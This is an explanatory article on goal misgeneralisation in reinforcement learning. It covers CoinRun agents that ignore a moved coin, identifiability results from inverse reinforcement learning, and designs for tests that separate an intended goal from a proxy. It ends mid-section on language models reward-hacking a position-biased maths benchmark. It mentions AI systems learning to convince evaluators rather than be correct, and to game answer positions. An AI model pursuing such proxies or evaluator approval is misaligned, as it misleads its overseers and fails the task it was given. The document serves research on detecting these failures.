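# How many experiments it takes to tell an agent's intended goal from a correlated proxy

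## Why behaviour in training cannot show which goal an agent has

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a machine learning system stays competent in new surroundings but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) acts, receives numerical rewards, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of them. If two things always went together during training, such as a coin and the place where it lay, the rewards and the agent's behaviour are consistent with either one being the goal. To tell the two goals apart, an experimenter must change the surroundings and watch what the agent does. The number of experiments needed depends on how many goals are possible, how the experimenter chooses the changes, and what counts as an experiment.

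### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the far left of a level and the coin lies at the far right, with stationary and moving obstacles in between. The run ends when the agent touches an obstacle or collects the coin, and the coin is the only reward. A generator builds each level from a numerical seed, so the supply of levels is practically endless and memorising one route doesn't help.

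Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps. Then they moved the coin to random places that the agent could still reach. The agent dodged enemies and cleared obstacles as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. When it did collect the coin, it was mostly by accident.

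Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training at the same scale and put numbers on the result. Their agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels. That looks like partial success until one sees the comparison: a crude script that only ever moves right, sometimes jumping, got the coin 55.50 per cent of the time. The coin often lies on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the remaining 3.63 points plausibly reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, and they show it jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin sits in plain view behind it. (They scored runs differently from Koch and colleagues, so the two studies' figures are not comparable.)

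The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the coin experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation, and describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location. That is a fair summary, but moving the coin does not by itself establish it. An agent would behave the same way in these levels whether it was heading for the coin's old location, heading for the end wall or just moving right. In a later version of their study, Koch and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward (the "critic") gave its highest values just before the wall, so anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from those estimates would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

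Koch and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the coin in a random place 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of the time, and tested each one on levels where the coin's place was always random. As the share rose, the agents skipped the coin less often, and even 2 per cent made a large difference. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. Training had to separate the coin from the end of the level some of the time, but it did not have to cover every place where a coin might turn up.

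### Environments, policies and a small causal graph

The *environment* consists of the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take, and the rules by which actions change states, but not the reward. A *reward function* assigns numbers to states or actions, and it can represent either what an agent pursues or what its designers rewarded it for. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. In CoinRun, the *intended goal* is to get the coin. Reaching the end of the level is a *proxy*, a different goal that earned about the same reward in training because it was correlated with the intended one.

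A *causal graph* shows where the correlation comes from. It is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The following one is an illustration and comes from none of the studies:

```
                  level generator
                   /           \
                  v             v
        end of the level    coin's position
                  \             /
                   ?           ?
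                    v         v
                   agent's path
```

The level generator determines both where the level ends and where the coin is, so the two never vary independently in training. The agent's path depends on the coin's position if it is pursuing the coin, and on the end of the level if it is pursuing that. Either goal alone would explain every training run, so the runs can't show which one the agent has.

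An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Placing the coin by hand or at random removes the arrow from the generator to the coin and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. The experimenter can then see whether the agent's path changes with the coin. Sampling more levels from the same generator does not remove that arrow.

### When two goals fit the same training

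*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls this situation *goal-environment ambiguity*. Let S be the set of training distributions, meaning the various ways the environment's variables came out during training. The environment is ambiguous between the training objective U and another objective Ũ if, under every distribution in S, the two objectives make exactly the same policies optimal. Ordinary CoinRun is an example. U rewards getting the coin and Ũ rewards reaching the end of the level, so when the coin is at the end, the best way to play is the same for both.

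Their Lemma 1 concerns a training procedure that may return any agent whose policy is optimal under all the training distributions. Suppose the environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ, and that under some other distribution every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly by U. Then the procedure may return an agent that pursues Ũ outside training.

The lemma follows almost directly from the definitions. An agent that always does whatever is best for Ũ also does whatever is best for U within S, so it has a perfect record in training and belongs to the set that the procedure may return. Under the distribution where the objectives diverge, the same agent will do very badly by U while remaining perfectly competent. Friedl and colleagues then apply the lemma to AI systems that answer questions, for which the rival goals may differ only where the evaluator cannot see.

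The lemma shows that the bad outcome is possible but does not give its probability. Real training procedures favour some goals over others. Koch and colleagues suggest that an agent is more likely to learn a proxy if the proxy gives reward more often along the way or is simpler than the true reward, and "move right" is a very simple proxy.

So far, there is little evidence that one can skip the experiments and predict the goal from what is known about such preferences. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went for the star, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, but their agents tended to favour shape over colour. They also found that goals from an early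 stage of training could persist through a later one with a different objective. They get good predictions from an agent's full training history, but building and checking the predictor took a great many tests.

### Why more of the same data does not help

A longer record of training behaviour cannot show which goal an agent has. Suppose an observer is unsure whether a CoinRun agent pursues the coin or the end of the level, and expresses that uncertainty as odds. Each new run multiplies the odds by the probability of that run if the agent pursues the coin, divided by its probability if the agent pursues the end of the level. In ordinary CoinRun the two reward functions agree on every training level, so the two probabilities are equal and their ratio is 1. The odds are therefore the same after 100,000 levels as they were at the start.

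The agent's mistakes do not show which goal it has either, because when the coin is always at the end, every step matters equally to both goals. In some other environments, an imperfect agent might reveal its goal by being more careful at the steps that matter more to that goal.

Suppose the coin is moved, and that a coin-seeking agent would then collect it in 90 per cent of levels (an assumed figure), while an end-seeking agent would collect it in 55.5 per cent, like the crude script. A single missed coin is then 0.445/0.10, or about 4.5, times as probable for the end-seeker as for the coin-seeker, and two misses in a row are about 20 times as probable. A collected coin is weaker evidence, favouring the coin-seeker by only 1.6 to 1, because the end-seeker so often picks one up by accident. Collecting the coin would be much stronger evidence if it were on a side ledge, off any rightward path.

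The change has to be one that makes the two goals call for different behaviour. New background colours would produce levels that the agent had never seen, but they would probably still leave the ratio at 1, since neither goal involves the background. Koch and colleagues connect this with inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer rewards from behaviour. In that field, Amin and Singh use the term *experimental unidentifiability* for cases where two reward functions both explain the behaviour observed so far but would call for different behaviour in some other situation. An experimenter can tell the two apart by creating that situation.

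Training data can also contain a few levels that separate the goals, as in the coin-placement sweep. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) work out when there are too few of these levels. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal, and distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than a set amount.

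Suppose that total reward on a level always lies between 0 and 1, and that a share α of training levels is distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training never reaches the exact optimum but stops within some tolerance ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, training can therefore settle on the proxy-pursuing policy. This is the core of their Theorem 1, which, like Friedl and colleagues' lemma, shows only that this outcome is possible.

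In their experiments with ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, agents in two of the three maze games kept pursuing the proxy until about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough. They also point out that Koch and colleagues tested no share between 0 and 2 per cent in CoinRun, so 2 per cent is not necessarily the minimum, even in that game.

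All these percentages concern how to give an agent the intended goal. Finding out which goal a trained agent already has can take far fewer levels with a misplaced coin. At 2 per cent, a training set of 100,000 levels contains about 2,000 of them, but a tester might learn most of how the agent treats the coin from a few dozen.

### Experiments, interventions and trials

"A few dozen" of what, though? The word "experiments" can hide three quantities. An *experiment*, in the sense used from here on, is one altered environment in which someone observes the agent. An experiment contains one or more interventions, made at the same time. And it usually needs several *trials*, a trial being one run of the agent. The studies above look very different depending on which column one reads:

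| Study | Experiments | Interventions in each | Trials in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, moved coin | 1 | 1 (coin's position) | 50,000 |
| Koch and colleagues, permeable wall | 1 | 2 (wall, and coin out of the way) | 114 |
| Brown and Young, pairs of objects | 276 | 2 (which two objects appear) | 100 |

Some of these entries depend on judgement. The moved coin counts as one experiment because a single rule, "place the coin at random", generated all the levels. Counting each coin position as a separate environment would give thousands. The second intervention in the permeable-wall test is inferred, because if the coin had stayed in front of the wall, the agent would have touched it and ended the run without revealing anything about the wall.

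That test also shows that one experiment can distinguish three goals if it combines two interventions. The candidate goals are to get the coin, to reach the wall and to move right. Moving the coin alone distinguishes the first goal from the other two, but not those two from each other. If the wall is also made permeable, an agent that wants the coin stops at the coin, one that wants to reach the wall stops there, and one that wants to move right goes through it.

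With 50,000 trials, the standard error on Armstrong and colleagues' 59.13 per cent is only about 0.2 percentage points, so the agent's lead over the script is very unlikely to be luck. But the lead could have come from a slight tendency to move towards coins or from skill with obstacles, and another 50,000 runs on the same levels would have measured the lead more precisely without explaining it. The explanation came from looking at what the agent did after passing the coin.

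At the other extreme, Brown and Young used 24 objects, one for each combination of four colours and six shapes, which gave 276 pairs. They ran every agent 100 times on every pair, or 27,600 runs per agent. A study can run many more experiments than its question requires, and they did not strictly need all of these pairs. They gave each object a single score, fitted on three quarters of the pairs. For 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

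The number of experiments needed depends on what counts as one experiment, and it makes sense to count whatever takes the most resources. For a simulated agent, another run takes little computing, while a new environment may take a programmer a week to build. For a robot in a warehouse, the runs themselves may take the most resources.

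## Listing the candidate goals and deciding which differences matter

An experiment can only separate goals that someone has thought of, so before designing one, the experimenter has to list the *candidate goals*, which are all the goals the experiments are supposed to tell apart. Because a longer list usually takes more experiments, it also helps to know which goals lead to the same behaviour everywhere and which differ only in ways that will never matter.

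### Drawing up the list

The obvious candidates are the features of the environment that predicted reward in training. For each feature, one can estimate how much reward an agent would have earned by pursuing it alone. In ordinary CoinRun, getting the coin, reaching the end wall, heading for the coin's usual place and moving right all earn about the same, so all four go on the list. Simple proxies that give reward more often, such as moving right, deserve particular attention.

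Candidate goals can also differ in whether they depend on appearance. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an agent in a 3D world that trained by following a red expert bot, which visited a set of spheres in the right order. The intended goal was to visit the spheres, but the agent learned to follow the red bot. It kept following when an "anti-expert" visited the spheres in the wrong order, and it ignored signs that it was earning negative reward. The agent's goal could be to follow anything red or to follow any companion, and telling these apart would require a companion of another colour.

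Listing the features that correlate with reward will miss some candidate goals. In the maze experiments by Brown and Young, training on one feature sometimes led an agent to value or devalue a different one. Goals from an early stage of training can also persist, so the list should cover every stage.

If a person or a program scored the agent's work, the evaluator's approval is also a candidate goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. This candidate remains even if the scoring is faultless. Friedl and colleagues imagine an AI system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers cannot check answers about it directly. A system that reports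 its best guess and one that gives whatever answer the evaluator would accept could both have perfect records on the questions the developers can check.

Finally, an agent may pursue several things at once. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of an agent that always takes a shortest path to a square x in a maze. The agent may value only x, or it may also value a square y somewhat less and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x goes that way. A different maze, with y at most 4 steps away and x at least 11, can distinguish these possibilities, because an agent that also values y would go to y instead of x.

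That choice also limits the possible weights in the mixture. If the agent's rewards are multiplied by 0.8 for each step of delay (an assumed figure) and it stays at whichever square it reaches, then y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent, as much as x. Testing the agent in more mazes could narrow the range.

### When the true goal is missing from the list

If the true goal is missing from the list, the experiments show no visible sign of failure. Suppose a CoinRun agent's true goal is to move right, but the experimenter has listed only getting the coin and reaching the end wall. The experimenter puts the coin on side ledges, where a coin-seeker would miss it in 10 per cent of levels and a wall-seeker in 95 per cent (both figures assumed). The agent misses it all ten times. Each miss multiplies the odds in favour of the wall by 9.5, so together the ten misses favour the wall over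 the coin by about 6 billion to 1.

That conclusion is wrong, and more levels of the same kind would only make it seem better supported. The odds cover only the listed goals, and "move right" was not listed. An agent with that goal would behave just like a wall-seeker until someone made the wall permeable.

Experimental results sometimes show that the list is missing a goal. If the maze agent values both x and y, but the list contains only "x alone" and "y alone", the results from one maze will clearly support "x alone" and those from another will clearly support "y alone", so neither entry can explain both.

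*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) formalises the problem of a candidate list that may omit the true goal. Researchers using inverse reinforcement learning often consider only a set of likely reward functions. If the true reward function is in that set with probability 1 − δ, and the method is reliable within the set, then the method is right with probability at least 1 − δ. So if there is a 10 per cent chance that the list omits the true goal, the guarantee stays at 90 per cent however many trials the experimenter runs.

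One partial safeguard is to hold back a few environments, use the winning candidate goal to predict the agent's behaviour in them, and then check the predictions. Brown and Young did something similar with their held-out pairs of objects.

### Differences that no experiment can reveal

Some candidate goals never lead to different behaviour because their rewards express the same incentives with different numbers. Amin and Singh call this *representational unidentifiability*, and no experiment can remove it. Further experiments can remove experimental unidentifiability, where two rewards lead to the same behaviour only in the situations tried so far.

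Two reward functions are *behaviourally equivalent* if they make the same policies optimal in every environment with the same states, whatever the available actions, the rules for moving between states and the discount factor. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay.

Adding a constant c to the reward of every state gives an equivalent reward function. Every policy now collects an extra c + γc + γ²c + …, which comes to c/(1 − γ) whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies stays as it was. Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every policy's total by that number, and this keeps the ranking too. (A negative number would reverse it.)

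The argument assumes that the agent collects reward forever, and it can fail for games that end. Brown and Young's agents received 1 for reaching the goal object, which ended the run, and −0.1 for every other step, with a limit of 200 steps. Adding 0.2 to each of these rewards would give an agent 1.2 for reaching the object, but 0.1 × 200 = 20 for wandering until the step limit. Ignoring discounting, an agent trained on these rewards should avoid the object. Also giving the agent 0.2 for every step after the run ends would restore the equivalence.

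To get rid of duplicates, Amin and Singh convert every reward function that is not constant to a *canonical form*, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1:

```
canonical R = (R − min R) / (max R − min R)
```

If four states have rewards (1, 2, 3, 4), subtracting the minimum gives (0, 1, 2, 3), and dividing by 3 then gives the canonical form, (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Amin and Singh prove that two reward functions are behaviourally equivalent exactly when they have the same canonical form.

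The values in between therefore matter, even when two agents rank the states in the same order. Compare (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) with (0, 1/2, 2/3, 1), and let the agent choose between the second state for certain and a gamble: a 40 per cent chance of the best state, otherwise the worst. The gamble is worth 0.4. An agent that values the second state at 1/3 will gamble, and one that values it at 1/2 will not. (Amin and Singh also use such gambles in their method for recovering a whole reward function.)

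No series of experiments can rule out a constant reward function, because if all states are worth the same, every policy is optimal, including the one the agent follows. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to identify the agent's reward only if it is not constant. In practice, an experimenter can add an assumption about how an indifferent agent would act. If it would choose between a coin and a gem at random, the probability that it would pick the coin 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

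### What one observed policy leaves open

Even without duplicates, behaviour in a single environment is compatible with many rewards. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out exactly which ones in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). A policy π is optimal for a reward function R if and only if, for every action a:

```
(Pπ − Pa) (I − γPπ)⁻¹ R ≥ 0
```

- R is a column of numbers, one reward for each state.
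- Pa is a table of probabilities. Its row for state s gives the chance of moving to each state after taking action a in s.
- Pπ is the same kind of table for the agent's policy, so its row for s uses the action that the agent actually takes there.
- γ is the discount factor, and I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.
- "≥ 0" has to hold separately for every state.

Reading the formula from right to left, the inverse (I − γPπ)⁻¹ equals I + γPπ + γ²Pπ² + …, so multiplying it by R gives the total discounted reward the agent will collect from each state if it follows its policy. Multiplying by Pπ − Pa then compares these totals for the states the policy's action leads to and the states action a leads to. The condition holds if the agent could never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy. In that case, it can't gain by departing from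 the policy several times either.

For example, suppose a corridor has three squares, and the agent can step left or right, or stay put by bumping into an end. It always goes right and then stays at the right-hand end. With γ = 0.9, the condition reduces to requiring that the right-hand square be worth at least as much as the middle one, and that the left-hand square be worth no more than 0.1 times the middle plus 0.9 times the right.

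The rewards (0, 0, 1), (0, 1/2, 1) and (0.8, 0, 1) all qualify, although in the last case the agent likes the left-hand square nearly as much as the right-hand one. If a wall separates the middle and right-hand squares and the agent is to the left of it, an agent with rewards (0.8, 0, 1) goes to the left-hand square, one with (0, 1/2, 1) goes to the middle, and one with (0, 0, 1) has no preference between the two.

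The condition is linear in R, so a whole region of reward functions always satisfies it. If two reward functions satisfy it, so does any sum of the two with positive weights. For example, if getting the coin and reaching the end both explain what an agent did in some environment, every mixture of them does too.

Ng and Russell's method uses rules of thumb to pick one reward function from the region. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, the rules favor rewards that are small and that make the agent's action clearly better than the next best. They may give a sensible guess, but they are not evidence about the agent.

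### Rewards for actions and transitions

So far, rewards have depended only on the state. If they can also depend on the action, behaviour determines less of the reward function, even when the agent is noisy and its mistakes carry information. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) consider agents that take every action sometimes and better actions more often. With n states and k actions, the reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so n of the rewards can still be chosen freely. In the three-square corridor, that would be three out of six.

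Rewards can also depend on the whole transition, from state s by action a to the next state s′. *Potential shaping* then changes the reward function without changing which policies are best. One chooses any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and sets:

```
R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

The additions cancel along the agent's route because the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it. Over an endless run, they sum to −Φ of the starting state, which the agent can't affect. In the undiscounted case, the extra rewards around any closed loop must add up to zero (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which Φ is the same in every state.

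Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that no other kind of addition is guaranteed to preserve the best policies without more knowledge of the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where one has certain kinds of knowledge about how actions change states.

Potential shaping helps to decide which goals need separate entries when some reward the agent more often than others. Suppose an agent values the coin and also gets a small bonus for each step towards it and a matching penalty for each step away. Its best policies are the same as those of an agent that values only the coin, so the two goals can share one entry. Without the penalty, the agent could earn bonuses indefinitely by stepping back and forth, so that goal needs its own entry.

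Even more goals are indistinguishable within a single environment. Suppose a jump lands on a ledge half the time and on the floor half the time. A reward of 1 for landing on the ledge and a reward of 1 for landing on the floor both make the jump worth 0.5, so they have the same effect on whether the agent jumps. If the experimenter changes the chances to 90 per cent for the ledge and 10 per cent for the floor, the jump is worth 0.9 under the first reward and 0.1 under the second. Likewise, while all the walls are solid, the experimenter cannot learn from the agent's behaviour what it would gain by passing through one.

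*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that when rewards may depend on the next state, a reward function that fits perfectly under one set of transition rules can be almost arbitrary wherever the rules change. An experimenter can therefore change the rules to tell candidate goals apart, and it would be a mistake to merge two candidates just because they agree in one environment.

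### Does the agent want something else, or is it just bad at this?

An agent that runs past a coin may not want it, or may want it and fail to get it. We can infer an agent's goal from its behaviour only if we assume something about how competently it pursues that goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) developed this into a general objection in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

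One can divide an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce that policy. Reversing the sign of the reward and reversing the planner to match also leaves the policy unchanged. An agent that likes coins and is good at collecting them therefore behaves the same as one that hates coins and always does the worst thing for itself.

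Observing the agent in more environments does not help, because the reversed pair produces the same behaviour in all of them. Choosing the simplest explanation does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, in any reasonable programming language, the reversed pair takes about as long to describe as the original, and some absurd pairs are among the shortest. They conclude that we need assumptions that cannot be learned from observation.

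They were writing about human preferences, where getting the sign wrong would be disastrous for anyone trying to give people what they want. Someone who only needs to predict a trained agent can ignore part of this problem, because a coin-seeker and a perfectly self-defeating coin-hater will do the same things everywhere. The ambiguity matters if the agent's competence might change between the experiment and its eventual use. For example, an agent that missed coins because it did not recognise them on ledges may start collecting them after more training.

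The most common reply is to assume that the agent is close to optimal, but the exact form of the assumption matters. Skalse and Abate's 2022 analysis found that a model of perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error in the model. A *Boltzmann-rational* model, in which the agent takes better actions with exponentially higher probability, is much safer. Even if the real agent doesn't fit this model exactly, the inferred reward function has the correct optimal policies, provided that the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

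When all reward functions are possible, none of the standard models can identify exactly which policies are best if the discount factor or transition rules are wrong. These errors can matter less with a short list of candidates. If each candidate rewards only a single transition, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best, so a mistake about it does no harm.

A second reply is to test separately whether the agent can reach the coin at all. Otherwise the experimenter may misjudge which options the agent had. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Freedman and colleagues had found such misjudgements were sometimes catastrophic for the inference.

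One can also model the agent's errors. According to the same review, Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but these errors shrink as the models improve. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model from data and ran into serious practical difficulties.

Trained agents should be easier to model than people in one respect. An experimenter can train a second agent with the coin placed at random, so that it does well by seeking the coin, and measure how often it misses. That rate could replace the 10 per cent miss rate assumed in the earlier example, as long as the two agents are similar enough.

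### When to stop separating goals

An experimenter rarely needs to find the one true reward function. Uncertainty about the reward is harmless if all the remaining reward functions lead to the same outcome in the intended application. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call the amount of uncertainty an application can accept its *ambiguity tolerance*.

A reasonable stopping rule is to separate only the goals whose best policies differ materially in the environments where the agent will be used. For each candidate, the experimenter estimates how much worse the agent would do on the intended goal if it followed that candidate's best policy. If a candidate has several best policies, the estimate should use the one that is worst for the intended goal.

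Deciding whether two goals differ materially requires a numerical threshold, and the literature does not provide one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that a standard definition of goal misgeneralisation requires the agent to receive low reward under the intended goal without formally defining "low". The agent's users have to set the threshold, preferably before seeing any results.

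Suppose losing 1 per cent of coins is acceptable. The script that only moves right missed 44.5 per cent of misplaced coins. If 1 coin in 100 is misplaced where the agent will be used, an agent that seeks the end of the level and has the same miss rate loses about 0.4 per cent of all coins, so there is no need to test for that goal. If 1 in 5 is misplaced, it loses about 9 per cent, and the experiment is worth running. But a low average loss can include a rare disaster, so if missing one particular object could injure someone, the limit should apply to the worst environment.

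Applied to levels where the walls are solid and the coin may be anywhere, the rule shortens the CoinRun list considerably:

| Candidate goal | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Get the coin, worth 10 instead of 1 | Merge with getting the coin |
| Get the coin, with a bonus for approaching it and a matching penalty for retreating | Merge with getting the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Separate from getting the coin |
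| Head for the coin's usual place | Merge with reaching the end wall |
| Move right | Merge with reaching the end wall |
| Get the coin if it is close, otherwise reach the end | Separate if it would skip too many coins |

The merged entries should stay on file, because moving right and reaching the wall will need to be separated if a later version of the game has gaps in the end wall.

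## Building a test in which the goals disagree

Once experimenters have a short list of candidate goals, they can look for environments in which those goals would lead to different behaviour. Moving the coin in CoinRun created one such environment. Experimenters can also use several other methods, which are suited to slightly different questions.

Four kinds of test are easier to compare in a simpler game. In Cheese on a Dish, one of three games that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, a mouse in a maze earns 1 point for reaching a piece of cheese. Suppose the cheese was always on a dish during training. Reaching the cheese is then the intended goal, and reaching the dish is a proxy. An experimenter can put the cheese and the dish in different places (a conflict test), remove one of them (a removal test), swap their positions (a swap test), or move one farther away until the mouse goes to the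 other (a distance test).

### Conflict, removal, swap and price

A conflict test places the cheese and the dish in different directions, and the experimenter records which one the mouse reaches first. The test must also allow for a result of "neither". Brown and Young, whose agents chose between pairs of coloured shapes, recorded this result when an agent hadn't reached either object after 200 steps.

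An agent can appear to choose an object that it reached by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach a yellow line, then tested one of them with the line and an invisible second object. The agent stepped on the invisible object in about 20 per cent of runs because it was on the way. They therefore treated 80 per cent, rather than 100, as a full preference.

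A conflict test shows which object the mouse prefers, but the mouse may also value the other one. To check, the experimenter can leave only the dish in the maze, and then only the cheese. If the mouse prefers the cheese but still heads for the dish when the cheese is absent, it probably values both.

Conflict and removal can point in opposite directions, as research on image recognition shows. Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. Convolutional neural networks, a common type of image classifier, more often named the texture, and many researchers concluded that these networks rely on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, tried removal instead. When they smoothed away the texture of ordinary photographs, a network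 called ResNet50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy. When they cut the photographs into small tiles and shuffled them, which destroys local shape, it kept only 28 per cent. (Some of that loss may be due to how strange a shuffled photograph looks.)

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) explains that a conflict test measures which cue dominates when the cues disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. The same is true for the mouse, so the conflict test is more relevant if cheese and dishes will lie in different places where the agent is used, and a removal test is more relevant if one of them will often be missing.

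Neither test controls for position. Suppose the cheese is at the left end of a corridor, the dish is at the right end, and the mouse goes left. It may want the cheese, or it may just go left. In a swap test, the experimenter exchanges the two objects and keeps everything else the same. A mouse that wants the cheese now goes right.

The experimenter can measure how much more the mouse values one object than the other by starting both at the same distance and moving the cheese back one step at a time. Suppose a run ends when the mouse reaches either object, and the discount factor is 0.95. If the mouse still chooses the cheese when it is 8 steps further away than the dish, but chooses the dish at 9 steps, the dish is worth between 0.95⁹ and 0.95⁸ times as much as the cheese, or 63 to 66 per cent. Without knowing the discount factor, the experimenter can't calculate this percentage, but the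 distance at which the mouse switches still helps to predict what it will do in other mazes.

Price tests come from research on animals. Tagliabue and Dung (2025) adapted them for language models in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*. Each model could move between four virtual rooms of letters. One room held letters on topics the model had said it liked, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism. After letting the models explore freely, Tagliabue and Dung introduced costs and rewards to see whether the models' choices changed. They also randomly assigned the types of letter to rooms in each session, so that a habit of entering room 2 would not be mistaken for an interest in coding. Stated preferences matched behavior more closely in some models and conditions than in others.

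For the mouse, the possible results are as follows. The table is a guide to interpretation and comes from none of the studies.

| Test | Experiments | Values only the cheese | Values only the dish | Values both | Can't cope with the altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 1 | Reaches the cheese first | Reaches the dish first | Reaches whichever is worth more to it, allowing for distance | Reaches neither, or stumbles on one |
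| Removal | 2 | Seeks the cheese, ignores the dish | Seeks the dish, ignores the cheese | Seeks whichever is there | Seeks neither effectively |
| Swap | 2 | Follows the cheese to its new place | Follows the dish to its new place | Follows the one it prefers | Makes no consistent choice |
| Price | 1 for each distance | Chooses the cheese at every distance | Chooses the dish at every distance | Switches at some distance | Has no clear switching point |

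An agent that wanders at random will reach the cheese first about half the time if the layout is symmetrical, so it can look as if it values both objects equally. Its longer runs show that it is wandering. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small mazes, a trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object, while a random one took 96.

A test that moves the cheese farther away to see when the mouse switches goals can also miss a preference if the maze is too small. A mouse that never switches may care only about the cheese, or the cheese may never have been far enough away to make it switch.

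### Scoring the goal and the proxy separately

If the mouse rarely gets the cheese in a conflict test, it may be pursuing the dish or it may be lost. To tell which, Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored each agent on the same distinguishing levels by both the intended goal and the proxy. They never used the proxy score in training. To check that the agents could still play, they also scored them by the intended goal on levels where the goals coincide.

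Their three games separate the goals in different ways:

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy | Goals coincide when | Goals usually differ when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | The cheese is in the corner | The cheese is elsewhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Both are on one square | They are on different squares |
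| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | There are 3 keys and 10 chests | There are 10 keys and 3 chests |

All the mazes measured 13 by 13 squares, and each test used 256 distinguishing levels. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison. When ordinary training included too few distinguishing levels, the agents still did well on levels where the goals coincided. On distinguishing levels they scored low on the intended goal and high on the proxy, whereas an agent that couldn't find its way would have scored low on both.

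The study's main purpose was to test a remedy, training more often on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score (its *regret*). In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training needed about 10 per cent of levels to be distinguishing, but every version of this method produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1 per cent of the original levels were distinguishing. The most advanced version, which calculated the best possible score exactly, worked well in all three games even at 1 in 100,000.

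The rules for ending a run affect what the two scores mean. In Cheese on a Dish, reaching either object ends the run, so the mouse has to choose. In Cheese in the Corner, only reaching the cheese ends it, so a mouse can visit the corner, then the cheese, and score on both. In Keys and Chests, the mouse needs a key for each chest, so collecting keys is sensible until it has enough for all of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore counted the keys it was carrying. The maze had only three chests, so a mouse holding more than three keys had probably come to value keys too highly.

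Some of the levels meant to distinguish the goals did not, because the program placed walls at random and sometimes cut the cheese off completely. Even a perfect agent couldn't have scored 100 per cent, so the agents trained only on distinguishing levels provided a more realistic ceiling.

### Language models that learned to answer A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a similar test on language models. They turned school maths problems into four-option multiple-choice questions, using 1,266 for training and 135 for testing. In the biased training set, the correct option was always A. The unbiased set had the same questions and options, but the correct option could be in any position.

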